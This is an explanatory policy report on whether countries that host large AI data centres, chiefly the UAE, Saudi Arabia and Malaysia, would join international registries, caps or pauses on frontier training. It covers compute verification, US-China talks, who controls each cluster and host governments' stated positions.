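# Would countries that host AI clusters join international limits on frontier training?

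## What would limits on frontier training ask of countries, and where do the talks stand?

Limits on frontier training are rules that governments would apply to the largest computations companies use to build AI models. No binding international limits exist. Some proposals would only require companies to report these computations, others would ban any above a set size, and the strictest would halt them. Most proposals focus on computer hardware because the leading models need so much of it. They would therefore involve countries that develop no leading models but host, or will soon host, some of the largest data centres, most prominently the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

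### Training, inference and large clusters

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the parameters. A computer has the model predict what comes next in a batch of text or other data, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. Developers measure the total work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal part. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its time.

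Inference is the running of a model that has already been trained. Each answer takes little computation, and machines in different cities can answer different users. Training is much harder to split up. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is still the common standard of comparison, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a large run might get 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take one chip about 8,000 years and a hundred thousand chips about a month. The chips can share the job only if they pool their corrections to the model after every batch. This requires a constant flow of data over very fast cables, so developers put the chips in one building or a few neighbouring ones. A group of chips linked in this way is a cluster. Analysts measure clusters that use other chips in H100-equivalents,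 the number of H100s that would give the same computing power.

Proposals for limits usually target chips and data centres because these are easier to track than algorithms and data, which travel as files that nobody can count at a border. Advanced AI chips come from a handful of firms and cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and large clusters of them need buildings with the power supply of a town.

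The same chips can do both training and inference, which complicates limits on training. A data centre built for inference can train a model if its internal cabling is fast enough. The two kinds of work have also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program rewards the good ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look much like inference to an outsider.

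### Registry, cap and pause

A registry requires companies that own many AI chips, run large clusters or train large models to report to an authority, but doesn't forbid any of these activities. The government needs a law that sets the reporting threshold, an office to receive the reports, penalties for failing to report, and a way to find unreported clusters. In the United States, President Joe Biden ordered his administration in October 2023 to collect reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and on single-site clusters above a set computing speed, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission once the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. An international registry would also require governments to share some of this information with each other or with a common body. It would have to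 settle who reports when one company owns the building, a second owns the chips, and a third, on another continent, owns the model.

A compute cap is a ban on training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. It needs all the machinery of a registry, and it needs it earlier. A run crosses the line partway through, perhaps weeks after it began, so an authority that learns of it from an annual report has nothing left to stop. The government would want advance notice of planned runs, a running count of FLOP while they last, and the legal power to make an operator shut a run down, with officials who can enter the site if the operator refuses. It would also need a rule on what to count. Developers train in stages, and they may build on an earlier model or use one model to write training data for another, so a cap that counted only the last stage would catch very little. And because methods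 improve, the same number of FLOP buys a more capable model each year. A cap that stays at one number therefore restrains capability less and less. (The thresholds in the draft treaties come later.)

A pause is a halt to training above some level, either for a set time or until some condition holds. It would apply to runs already under way, so a government would have to act within days. How a pause ends is harder to settle than how it starts. A set end date needs no interpretation, but a condition such as "until developers can show that they control their models" needs a body that every party trusts to decide when it has been met. During the pause, owners could use their chips for inference, which would reduce the cost but make cheating easier, because switching back to training takes no new equipment.

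### How anyone would check

The simplest check is to count a site's chips. Multiplying that number by the chips' speed and the time available gives the most FLOP the site could have performed, whatever its owner claims. Makers' sales records and export licences (government permissions to ship controlled goods to a named buyer) give a first estimate of where the chips went. Resale and smuggling make that estimate unreliable, so inspectors would still have to visit sites and compare serial numbers.

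A site's power draw also puts an upper limit on how much computing it can do. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network and cooling, so a hundred thousand of them draw about 140 megawatts. Utilities meter a load of that size, and satellites can see the substations and cooling plant. A 10-megawatt site can power about 7,000 H100s, which would fall just short of 10²⁶ FLOP if they ran continuously for a year. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so inspectors would have to keep updating the conversion from power to FLOP.

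Neither ceiling shows what the chips are computing. To find out, an inspector would have to examine the operator's logs, the traffic between machines, or saved copies of a half-trained model. With the saved copies, the inspector could rerun a short stretch of training and check whether the result matches the company's declaration. Companies will resist this, since a model's parameters are among their most valuable secrets and the inspectors may be foreign officials. No international inspectorate has run such checks on AI clusters, so the case that they would work rests on engineering estimates and analogies with other fields.

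Training spread over many small sites is the main technical threat to the scheme. Each site can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the copies are averaged, which cuts the traffic between sites enough for ordinary long-distance links. Ten of those 10-megawatt sites could together pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks if they lost nothing to coordination, though in practice they would lose something. Each site would fall below a reporting line that applies to single clusters, as the one in Biden's order did. If the sites were in several countries, no single government would see the whole run. An agreement could lower the reporting line or require developers to report runs wherever the machines are. A lower line would mean far more sites to inspect, while a reporting duty would depend on the developer's honesty and the reach of its own government.

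### What the United States and China have agreed

Any serious limit would need the consent of the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. Before the autumn of 2026, the two had barely begun to hold talks specifically about AI. On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they were planning their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. By the end of the month, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, had held a first session within their trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

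Late on 25 September, at the close of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced two results: a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua published the same two points, but used "artificial intelligence" where the Americans wrote "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers (*Urgent*, 2026). The agreement has little substance, and the White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Nearly two months later, the governments had still not told the public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*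 (2026).

Bessent has been the most specific about the agenda. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Earlier he had mentioned protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither list includes the size of training runs. This agenda is close to what *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended in July. It proposed that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating, leave export controls aside, and not attempt arms control, which in any ordinary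 sense would include a compute cap with inspectors.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and two larger claims came out of that meeting. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding concerns the military use of AI and would not limit training.

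On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xi had called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The official Chinese summary pledged more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. These statements are compatible with almost any kind of guardrail, including ones that don't restrict training runs.

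There are reasons to expect the modest kind. On the same day as Trump's announcement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese economist Cui Fan interpreted the American aim as managing risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. A cap or a pause would conflict with that aim because it would bind the leader first. The two governments are slow to complete even much smaller agreements. In November, their militaries were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing had revealed after the September visit, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). That report, dated 3 December,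 said the leaders' fourth meeting of the year was only days away. The Straits Times' November report on Bessent's speech said the meeting was expected to take place at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What people have only called for

The demands go much further than the agreements. They include the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, and the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published on 12 September. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first, but the other two depend on companies and governments it cannot bind. VOA reported that US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence,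 but one House member's call is far from a law.

The United Nations opened its own talks, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 July (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). At the opening, its Secretary-General asked for a global system of AI governance. China wants the UN at the centre, while the United States objects to global governance of AI altogether. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that the talks with China must not drift toward global governance, and Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20 to stay out of AI regulation.

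The dispute over venue decides which countries take part. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both in the UN, and Saudi Arabia is also in the G20, but neither has a seat in a dialogue run by Bessent and He. On 20 November Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players. He has a point if the measure is who trains the best models, but computers are distributed differently. Washington acts as though their location matters. Its chip rules of 16 November extend to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, and Trump announced at the same press conference that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

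If the United States and China agreed on a cap, each could enforce it on its own territory and try to enforce it on its own companies elsewhere. But a host state, meaning a country with a large cluster that foreigners finance, supply or run, has its own police and courts and controls who enters the building. If it did not join the agreement, restricted training could move there, a shift that economists writing about pollution or tax call leakage. A state whose absence weakens an agreement in this way is a holdout, whether it stays out on principle or because it hopes to be paid to join. The talks between Washington and Beijing have so far left open whether host states would sign and what they would want in return.

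## Which countries host large foreign-financed clusters, and who runs them?

Most of the capacity that would give the Gulf states a say in a training agreement does not exist yet. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 11 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres between them, but by late November 2026 very little of it was running. The largest known AI site outside the United States was in Malaysia. The Gulf projects are only loosely "foreign-financed", because the Emirati and Saudi states put up much of the money themselves. American companies supply the chips, and at the biggest site they are also the operator and the main customer.

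### What is running and what is only planned

The UAE-US AI Campus is a site of about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi, meant for up to 5 GW of data centres. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. The later phases are still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42, a state-backed Emirati AI firm, leads the project in a consortium with American partners, under the plan in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

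The UAE's chips arrived late. On 6 May 2026 Georgia Adamson, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that the US had approved only a fraction of the chips in the 2025 deal and that none had reached the UAE (Broadband Breakfast, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*, 2026). Later that month the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first Nvidia shipment (UAE Preferred, *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment*, 2026). His embassy added that more chips were on the way and that the first 200 megawatts (MW) would start "very soon" (quoted in Wccftech, *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). Neither announcement gave the number of chips, and there is still no public count.

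The buildings seem nearly ready. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 MW as almost finished and reports that an executive at a state-owned AI company said work on the site never stopped during the war with Iran. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and company disclosures, still listed 0 MW running on 18 November, but that figure is weaker evidence than it appears because the latest image in its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* is a year old. Epoch expected the first two buildings to be operating in December 2026 and the full gigawatt around January 2028.

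Smaller AI clusters already run in the UAE. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, has one that serves government bodies, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026). Data centre electricity use puts an upper limit on the total size of these clusters. The National cites Wood Mackenzie figures showing that all Emirati data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 340 MW. Stargate's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much.

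In Saudi Arabia the gap between plan and delivery is wider. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, the national AI company, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain aims for about 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. Its latest deal with Nvidia covers 84 MW, about 27,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first 14 MW is due to start in the last quarter of 2026 and the other 70 MW from mid-2027, subject to final agreements. The full 84 MW would be less than 3 per cent of the 2030 target. Humain is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion from foreign and local investors, according to people who spoke to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah for *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

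Malaysia has more capacity running, though it gets far less attention in the debate over training limits. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* ranked DayOne Nusajaya fifth among known sites worldwide earlier in 2026, at 473 MW. The four larger sites were American, and new American construction has since pushed it out of the top five. DayOne is a Singapore company that grew out of the Chinese data-centre operator GDS. It rents space to tenants, who in this business usually bring their own chips. The Malaysian government therefore has no national champion inside the site through which it could pass instructions, whereas Abu Dhabi has G42.

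India and Norway are on the list because of announcements made in 2025. In October, Google said it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam, with the Indian companies AdaniConneX and Airtel. In July, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced Stargate Norway near Narvik, with 230 MW at first, room for another 290 MW, and OpenAI as the intended first customer. Such plans change quickly, and neither announcement is evidence of what is running today.

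| Host and main site | Running now | Announced | Who finances | Who owns the chips | Who operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Stargate UAE | 0 MW on Epoch AI's count of 18 November 2026; 200 MW due in December | 1 GW, within a 5 GW campus | G42 and its partners; shares not public | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | Unclear; 14 MW due by the end of 2026 | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Public Investment Fund; seeking outside investors | Probably Humain | Humain |
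| Malaysia: DayOne Nusajaya | 473 MW | Unclear | DayOne and its investors | Probably the tenants | DayOne runs the building |
| India: Visakhapatnam | Unclear | About 1 GW | Google, with Indian partners | Probably Google | Google |
| Norway: Narvik | Unclear | 230 MW, then 290 MW more | Nscale and Aker | Probably the Nscale–Aker venture | Nscale |

The table probably misses some sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that most sites in its database are in the United States and that its coverage of other countries is still growing. Announced capacity is also a poor guide to what will get built. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) cites estimates by the property firm JLL that the Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data centres of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning. Projects in planning are the easiest to cancel, and Trump's threat to tax American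 companies that build abroad could affect a regional pipeline that MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) valued at $153 billion.

### Who controls each layer of Stargate UAE

A limit on training would have to apply to whoever can start or stop a training run. At Stargate UAE, several parties each hold part of that power.

The Emirati government's strongest control over clusters is through land and electricity. State-backed companies plan generation, transmission and much of the demand together. Two of them, Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, are building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra to supply data centres. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project, due in 2027, should add another gigawatt around the clock. The UAE does not yet let companies sign their own contracts with power producers, so a foreign tenant that fell out with the government could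 not easily buy electricity from anyone else. It would have backup generators, but operators install those to cover grid failures, not to finish a month of training.

G42 builds the data centre. Its subsidiary Khazna runs large data-centre campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The government is therefore unlikely to need a new law to get the company's cooperation.

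It is less clear who owns the chips. Nvidia is to supply its GB300 systems, and Epoch lists G42 as the likely owner. But SemiAnalysis described the 2025 deal as allowing 500,000 top-end chips a year, with 20 per cent for G42 and the rest for American companies. The first phase will probably hold about 100,000 chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). Last year Washington approved 35,000 for G42, about a third of that number. G42 can buy more under the temporary licence exemption it received in July 2026, or its American partners can bring in their own chips. If Oracle owns some of the hardware, the government's influence over G42 does not extend to it.

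OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, and Cisco will provide security and network equipment, according to the Emirati president's office in mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The operator decides which jobs run, holds the administrators' passwords and loads the models, so in normal conditions a frontier run starts only if an American company starts it. Emirati officials could enter the data hall, but looking at the hardware would not show them what it was running. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. In practice that depends on the operator, and recent Nvidia chips have a mode meant to isolate a job from the machine's owner. The government does claim some authority over data centres. In November its head of cyber security,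 Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that the state had to secure them as "sovereign assets" and that protection had to reach every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026).

OpenAI is also the main customer. The UAE expects to be a customer too, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Emirati law applies on the site, American export rules still apply to the chips, and American law binds OpenAI and Oracle wherever they work. The contracts between the partners are private, so outsiders can't tell which courts would settle a dispute over an order to stop a training run.

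The government can therefore control the land, power and site access directly, and the building through G42. This would let it stop a training run, but not carry one out with OpenAI's models and staff. If the UAE wanted to train above an international cap, it would more likely use the chips G42 owns, with Emirati engineers. G42's cloud unit, Core42, already operates AI chips in several countries, and Abu Dhabi has an AI university and a state research laboratory. The resulting model would probably be weaker than one an American developer could train on the same hardware. Only a handful of countries have the computing power, data, talent and capital to develop competitive frontier models, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, and a national data centre still leaves its owner dependent on American technology.

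Humain belongs to the Saudi state, sells its own cloud service and will run the first 14 MW for its own customers. But 50 of the 70 MW due in 2027 will go to an American client that neither company has named. For now, the Saudi government has more control over its cluster than the Emirati government has over its own, though the Saudi cluster is much smaller.

### Data embassies

One Saudi proposal would weaken that control. In April 2025 the kingdom's telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let a foreign government, by agreement with Riyadh, keep data and services under its own law in a data centre in Saudi Arabia. Such a site is known as a data embassy. A second version would cover companies operating under an agreement of this kind, and a third would let a Saudi provider host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state. The regulator took comments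 until 14 May 2025. The draft's current status is uncertain, so it is safest to treat it as a proposal.

The existing model is much more modest. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. Gulf governments have discussed putting their own data abroad in the same way, partly because Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, but none has done so yet. Marks told EnterpriseAM that it was "a big ask" to have a country host workloads it can neither see nor own.

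A data embassy that held a training cluster, rather than a backup of a land registry, would matter for limits on frontier training. If the foreign-law zone covered the machine hall, Saudi inspectors might need the guest state's consent to enter it, and a compute cap signed by Saudi Arabia would have little effect there unless the guest state had signed too. Riyadh would still control the electricity and could shut down a site it was not allowed to inspect, but that would be a drastic response to a suspicion. No data embassy of that size exists, so this is an inference from the draft and from the Estonian case.

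### Training sites and inference sites

The public descriptions of Stargate UAE lean towards inference. The announcement from the president's office mentions "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers to nearby users, and Ellison's remark about agencies and companies also concerns using finished models. But SemiAnalysis expected the wider campus to serve both training and inference. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the whole Stargate programme as frontier-scale computing capacity but does not promise to train frontier models in Abu Dhabi. Humain's first 14 MW will serve cloud customers, and the 50 MW for its American client is for "advanced AI workloads", which could mean training or inference.

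These labels would not bind anyone. Aleria uses Nvidia systems for both large-scale training and inference at its sites in the UAE and the United States. Whether a site can switch from inference to training depends mostly on its internal cabling. In GB300 systems, 72 chips share very fast links inside one rack, which is enough for inference. A frontier training run also needs fast links among thousands of racks, plus storage that can absorb regular copies of the model during training. If the builders install that network from the start, as buyers of top-end Nvidia systems often do, switching to training only requires changes to scheduling and software. If they built a cheaper network, they would have to recable the halls, which could take months and would be hard to hide from inspectors. The partners have not published the network design of Stargate UAE.

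Distance between buildings can also limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI's ranking adds up the power of all buildings on a site, but Epoch warns that they may not be networked together. It expects Stargate UAE to have about ten 100 MW buildings, so a single run could use the whole gigawatt only if fast links join them. In September 2026 four sources told Reuters that, because of the Iranian attacks, the 5 GW campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the UAE, some of them underground. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the sources are right, the country's largest site would limit the biggest conventional run it could host, and 5 GW would overstate that limit several times over. The spread-out training methods described earlier could make up part of the difference.

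### What a 1 GW site could train

Suppose that one training job has a 1 GW site to itself, and take a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is five times the reporting line in Biden's order and about the size that outside estimates give for the largest runs of 2025. The time it takes is:

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × peak FLOP per second of each × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

At the earlier figures of 1.4 kilowatts (kW) and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per H100, 1 GW supports about 714,000 H100-equivalents. At 35 per cent of peak, the site performs 2.5×10²⁰ FLOP per second and completes the run in 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

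The power figure is the most doubtful input because it describes chips from 2022. Dividing Epoch's power figures by its computing capacity figures gives about 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI site by power, and 1.27 kW at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Stargate UAE comes to 0.79 kW in its first phase and 0.49 kW at completion, when Epoch expects it to use newer chips. These figures exclude cooling, which adds some power. Epoch calculated in January 2026 that all AI chips worldwide came to more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kW each, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). So 1.4 kW is too high for a site that opens in 2026 or later, and 23 days is too long.

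Epoch's figures support the speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100-equivalent. Epoch credits the finished Stargate UAE with 4×10²¹ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 2×10¹⁵ for each H100-equivalent. Training more often uses 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed to 10¹⁵. Some developers now train partly in 8 bits, and a run entirely in 8 bits would take half as long.

Nobody outside a company can observe what share of its chips' peak speed a training run achieves. The best public check is a run whose developer published both the total FLOP and the chip time. Meta reported 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP and about 31 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 34 per cent of peak. A much larger cluster might do worse, because failures are more frequent and chips spend more time waiting for each other.

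| Case | H100-equivalents | Days for 5×10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW at 1.4 kW each, 35% of peak | 714,000 | 23 |
| Same, but 20% of peak | 714,000 | 41 |
| Same, but 50% of peak | 714,000 | 16 |
| Same, but 8-bit numbers throughout | 714,000 | 12 |
| 1 GW at 0.84 kW each, as at Colossus 2 | 1,180,000 | 14 |
| Stargate UAE complete, on Epoch AI's projection | 2,021,000 | 8 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW, on the same projection | 253,000 | 65 |

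Under every set of assumptions here, the full gigawatt could finish such a run within about six weeks. The first phase, which is the more relevant case for the next year or so, would need about two months. It is also close to what the UAE might manage on its own, since the 2025 deal set aside 100,000 chips a year for G42, about as many as the first phase will hold. With only the 35,000 chips that Washington approved last year, the run would take around six months. If Humain's first 6,000 chips are as powerful as those planned for Abu Dhabi, they would need about three years, though they could pass the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP notification threshold in about three weeks.

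## What have host governments said and signed?

No host government has publicly promised to join a cap or a pause on frontier training, and none appears to have publicly refused. They have mostly signed declarations on AI safety and AI supply chains, which impose no duties on training. Emirati officials, who have said the most, expect the race to continue and want independent testing of the models it produces. The actions of the Emirati company G42 are better evidence of what a host would accept. It removed its Chinese equipment and offered American officials a live view of its chips so that it could buy more chips.

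### What Emirati officials have said

Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, told a summit in Abu Dhabi on 6 October 2026 that "nobody is going to slow down". He spoke 24 days after Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. Al Bannai is also secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees the state's AI laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). In the same talk, he called for independent reviews of frontier models, common benchmarks and safety standards that change with the technology, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). He argued that a model's developer should not be the only one to declare it safe.

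The remark about slowing down is a forecast about other countries, and he did not say that the UAE would refuse to sign a limit. He had made much the same argument 17 months earlier, in May 2025, when he called it "extremely hard to put any massive brakes on" AI and described the choice between braking and experimenting as "a big dilemma" (Cabral, 2025, *Governments urged to keep up with new tech*). Both times, he objected that rivals would carry on. A binding agreement between the United States and China would weaken that objection.

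Other parts of the October talk suggest that he would still be wary. He said that a country that could not control the weights (parameters) of the AI it used was "a hostage to someone else". In Gulf News' *You won't be able to miss them* (2026), he argues that nations with their own computing power, models and talent will shape the century, while those that borrow technology will follow. A government that thinks this way would worry that a cap would lock in the lead of countries that already have the best models.

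His testing proposal also falls short of a limit on training. He wanted scrutiny to depend on where people use a model, with more for a hospital than for an email program. Under such a rule, a developer could train at any scale as long as the finished model passed its tests.

Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, has put more weight on adoption, saying in September that too much focus on regulation could overshadow the technology's practical benefits (Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026)). Yet on 14 October he told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that every deployed AI agent had to connect to an "Agent Control Tower", with audits by humans and other agents, according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). So the government does not object to compulsory registers as such, though this one covers AI products in use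 and the government runs it itself.

The closest any Emirati body has come to accepting a pause is a company pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which G42 and TII were among 16 organisations to sign at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to set risk thresholds and, if they could not keep a model's risks below them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has reached them. The pledge also restricts TII less than it once did. Al Bannai said in October that the laboratory had competed at the frontier of large language models before it turned to smaller, specialised ones. Its largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

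### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The UAE's most recently signed texts belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres. The UAE and Qatar joined early in 2026. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after a summit in June, and that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. The founding text, the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*, fits that description. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and it mentions frontier models only as one of many areas for partnership.

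Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) carries the State Department's text, in which the signatories declare a "common understanding" that protecting the foundations of their economies is essential to their security. It defines sensitive technologies to include goods, software, materials, knowledge and the inputs used to make them. The National quotes a further condition, that their theft or transfer to hostile actors would give a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy, communications and computer networks, according to VOA (2026).

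All of this concerns who gets the technology. Neither the preamble nor the two definitions address the size or pace of training runs. The signatories do stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control". That wording suits export controls, but it would be a stretch to read a compute cap into it, because a cap also restricts companies that are entitled to use their chips.

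The declaration's only new activity is a set of working groups. The State Department proposed five, covering pro-innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, safe harbours and security hubs, and the security and resilience of "super intelligence". The governments discussed what these groups could deliver within six months, according to the Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026). A reporting rule for large training runs would fit best in the group on security and resilience, but there is no sign that anyone has proposed one.

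An earlier Pax Silica text is more relevant to limits, and its aims weigh against them. In June 2026, 35 economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" that lets companies "test, deploy, and scale" AI, and they intend to expand access to computing power and work on new data centres. The Gulf signatories were Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A government that later accepted a cap on frontier training would be acting against the spirit of the statement but would face no penalty.

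Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state who created Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that it would help to shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation (XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*). China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco signing by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings". Because China is outside Pax Silica, it would be a poor venue for settling training limits even if it took them up.

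### Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia, India and the UAE all signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In May 2024 the same three joined a ministerial statement in Seoul that came closer to addressing limits. The ministers agreed to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. These thresholds concerned what a model could do, and the ministers did not propose a compute threshold. The Paris statement contained neither capability nor compute thresholds.

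Saudi Arabia did not sign the Paris statement, according to the list of signatories in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and it was not among the ten countries in San Francisco. It deals with Washington mainly bilaterally. According to Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, the US Commerce Department gave Humain and G42 an allowance of 35,000 chips each in November 2025 and attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals. Saudi Arabia seems to have made no public statement for or against a cap, a pause or an international registry.

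India has signed far more and has stated its preferences more explicitly. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines concern India's own rules, but a government that puts innovation ahead of restraint at home would be unlikely to be an early supporter of an international pause.

Of the host countries, Malaysia has the largest running site but has said and signed the least. It signed neither the Bletchley nor the Paris statement, and it has no public position on training limits. Its most relevant act is a trade rule that, since July 2025, has required companies to get a permit and notify the authorities before exporting or re-exporting advanced American AI chips from Malaysia. The rule helps the US government trace smuggled chips and gives the Malaysian government some practice in keeping chip records. It doesn't cover what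 a tenant at DayOne Nusajaya does with chips that stay in the country.

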